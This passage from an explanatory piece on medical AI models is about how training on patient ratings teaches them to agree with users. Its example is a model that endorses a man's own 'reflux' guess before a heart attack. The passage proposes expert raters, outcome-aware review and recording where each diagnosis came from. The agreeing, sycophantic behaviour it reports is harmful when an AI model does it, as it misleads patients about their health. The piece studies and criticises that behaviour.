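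Training can also feed users' errors back into the model. Zuo and colleagues recommend that developers of medical models rely on professional supervision and expert feedback instead of unfiltered patient ratings. They did not test this, but the formula for training on raters' preferences shows how much the choice of raters could matter. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred an answer that agreed with the man about reflux, and training made the model agree 88% of the time. If 20% of doctors preferred that answer and doctors supplied a quarter of the ratings, the overall preference for agreement would fall to 50%, and the model would agree half of the time. If doctors supplied half of the ratings, the model would agree 12% of the time.

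Expert review is expensive, and experts have biases of their own, as the triage records from Bordeaux suggest. Reviewers also need to know what happened to the patient, because the antacid advice looks sensible until they learn of the heart attack. But knowing the outcome makes hindsight bias more likely. Reviewers could first rate the answer using only what the patient had told the model, then learn the outcome and record separately whether the model should have asked another question.

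Hospitals could also record the source of each diagnosis in the notes that models read. If the man's file lists "reflux", it should show whether he suggested it, a doctor diagnosed it or a model proposed it, and whether any test confirmed it. The next doctor or model could then avoid counting one guess as several independent findings. Recording this would add work for clinicians, and it would help only if they and the models took it into account.
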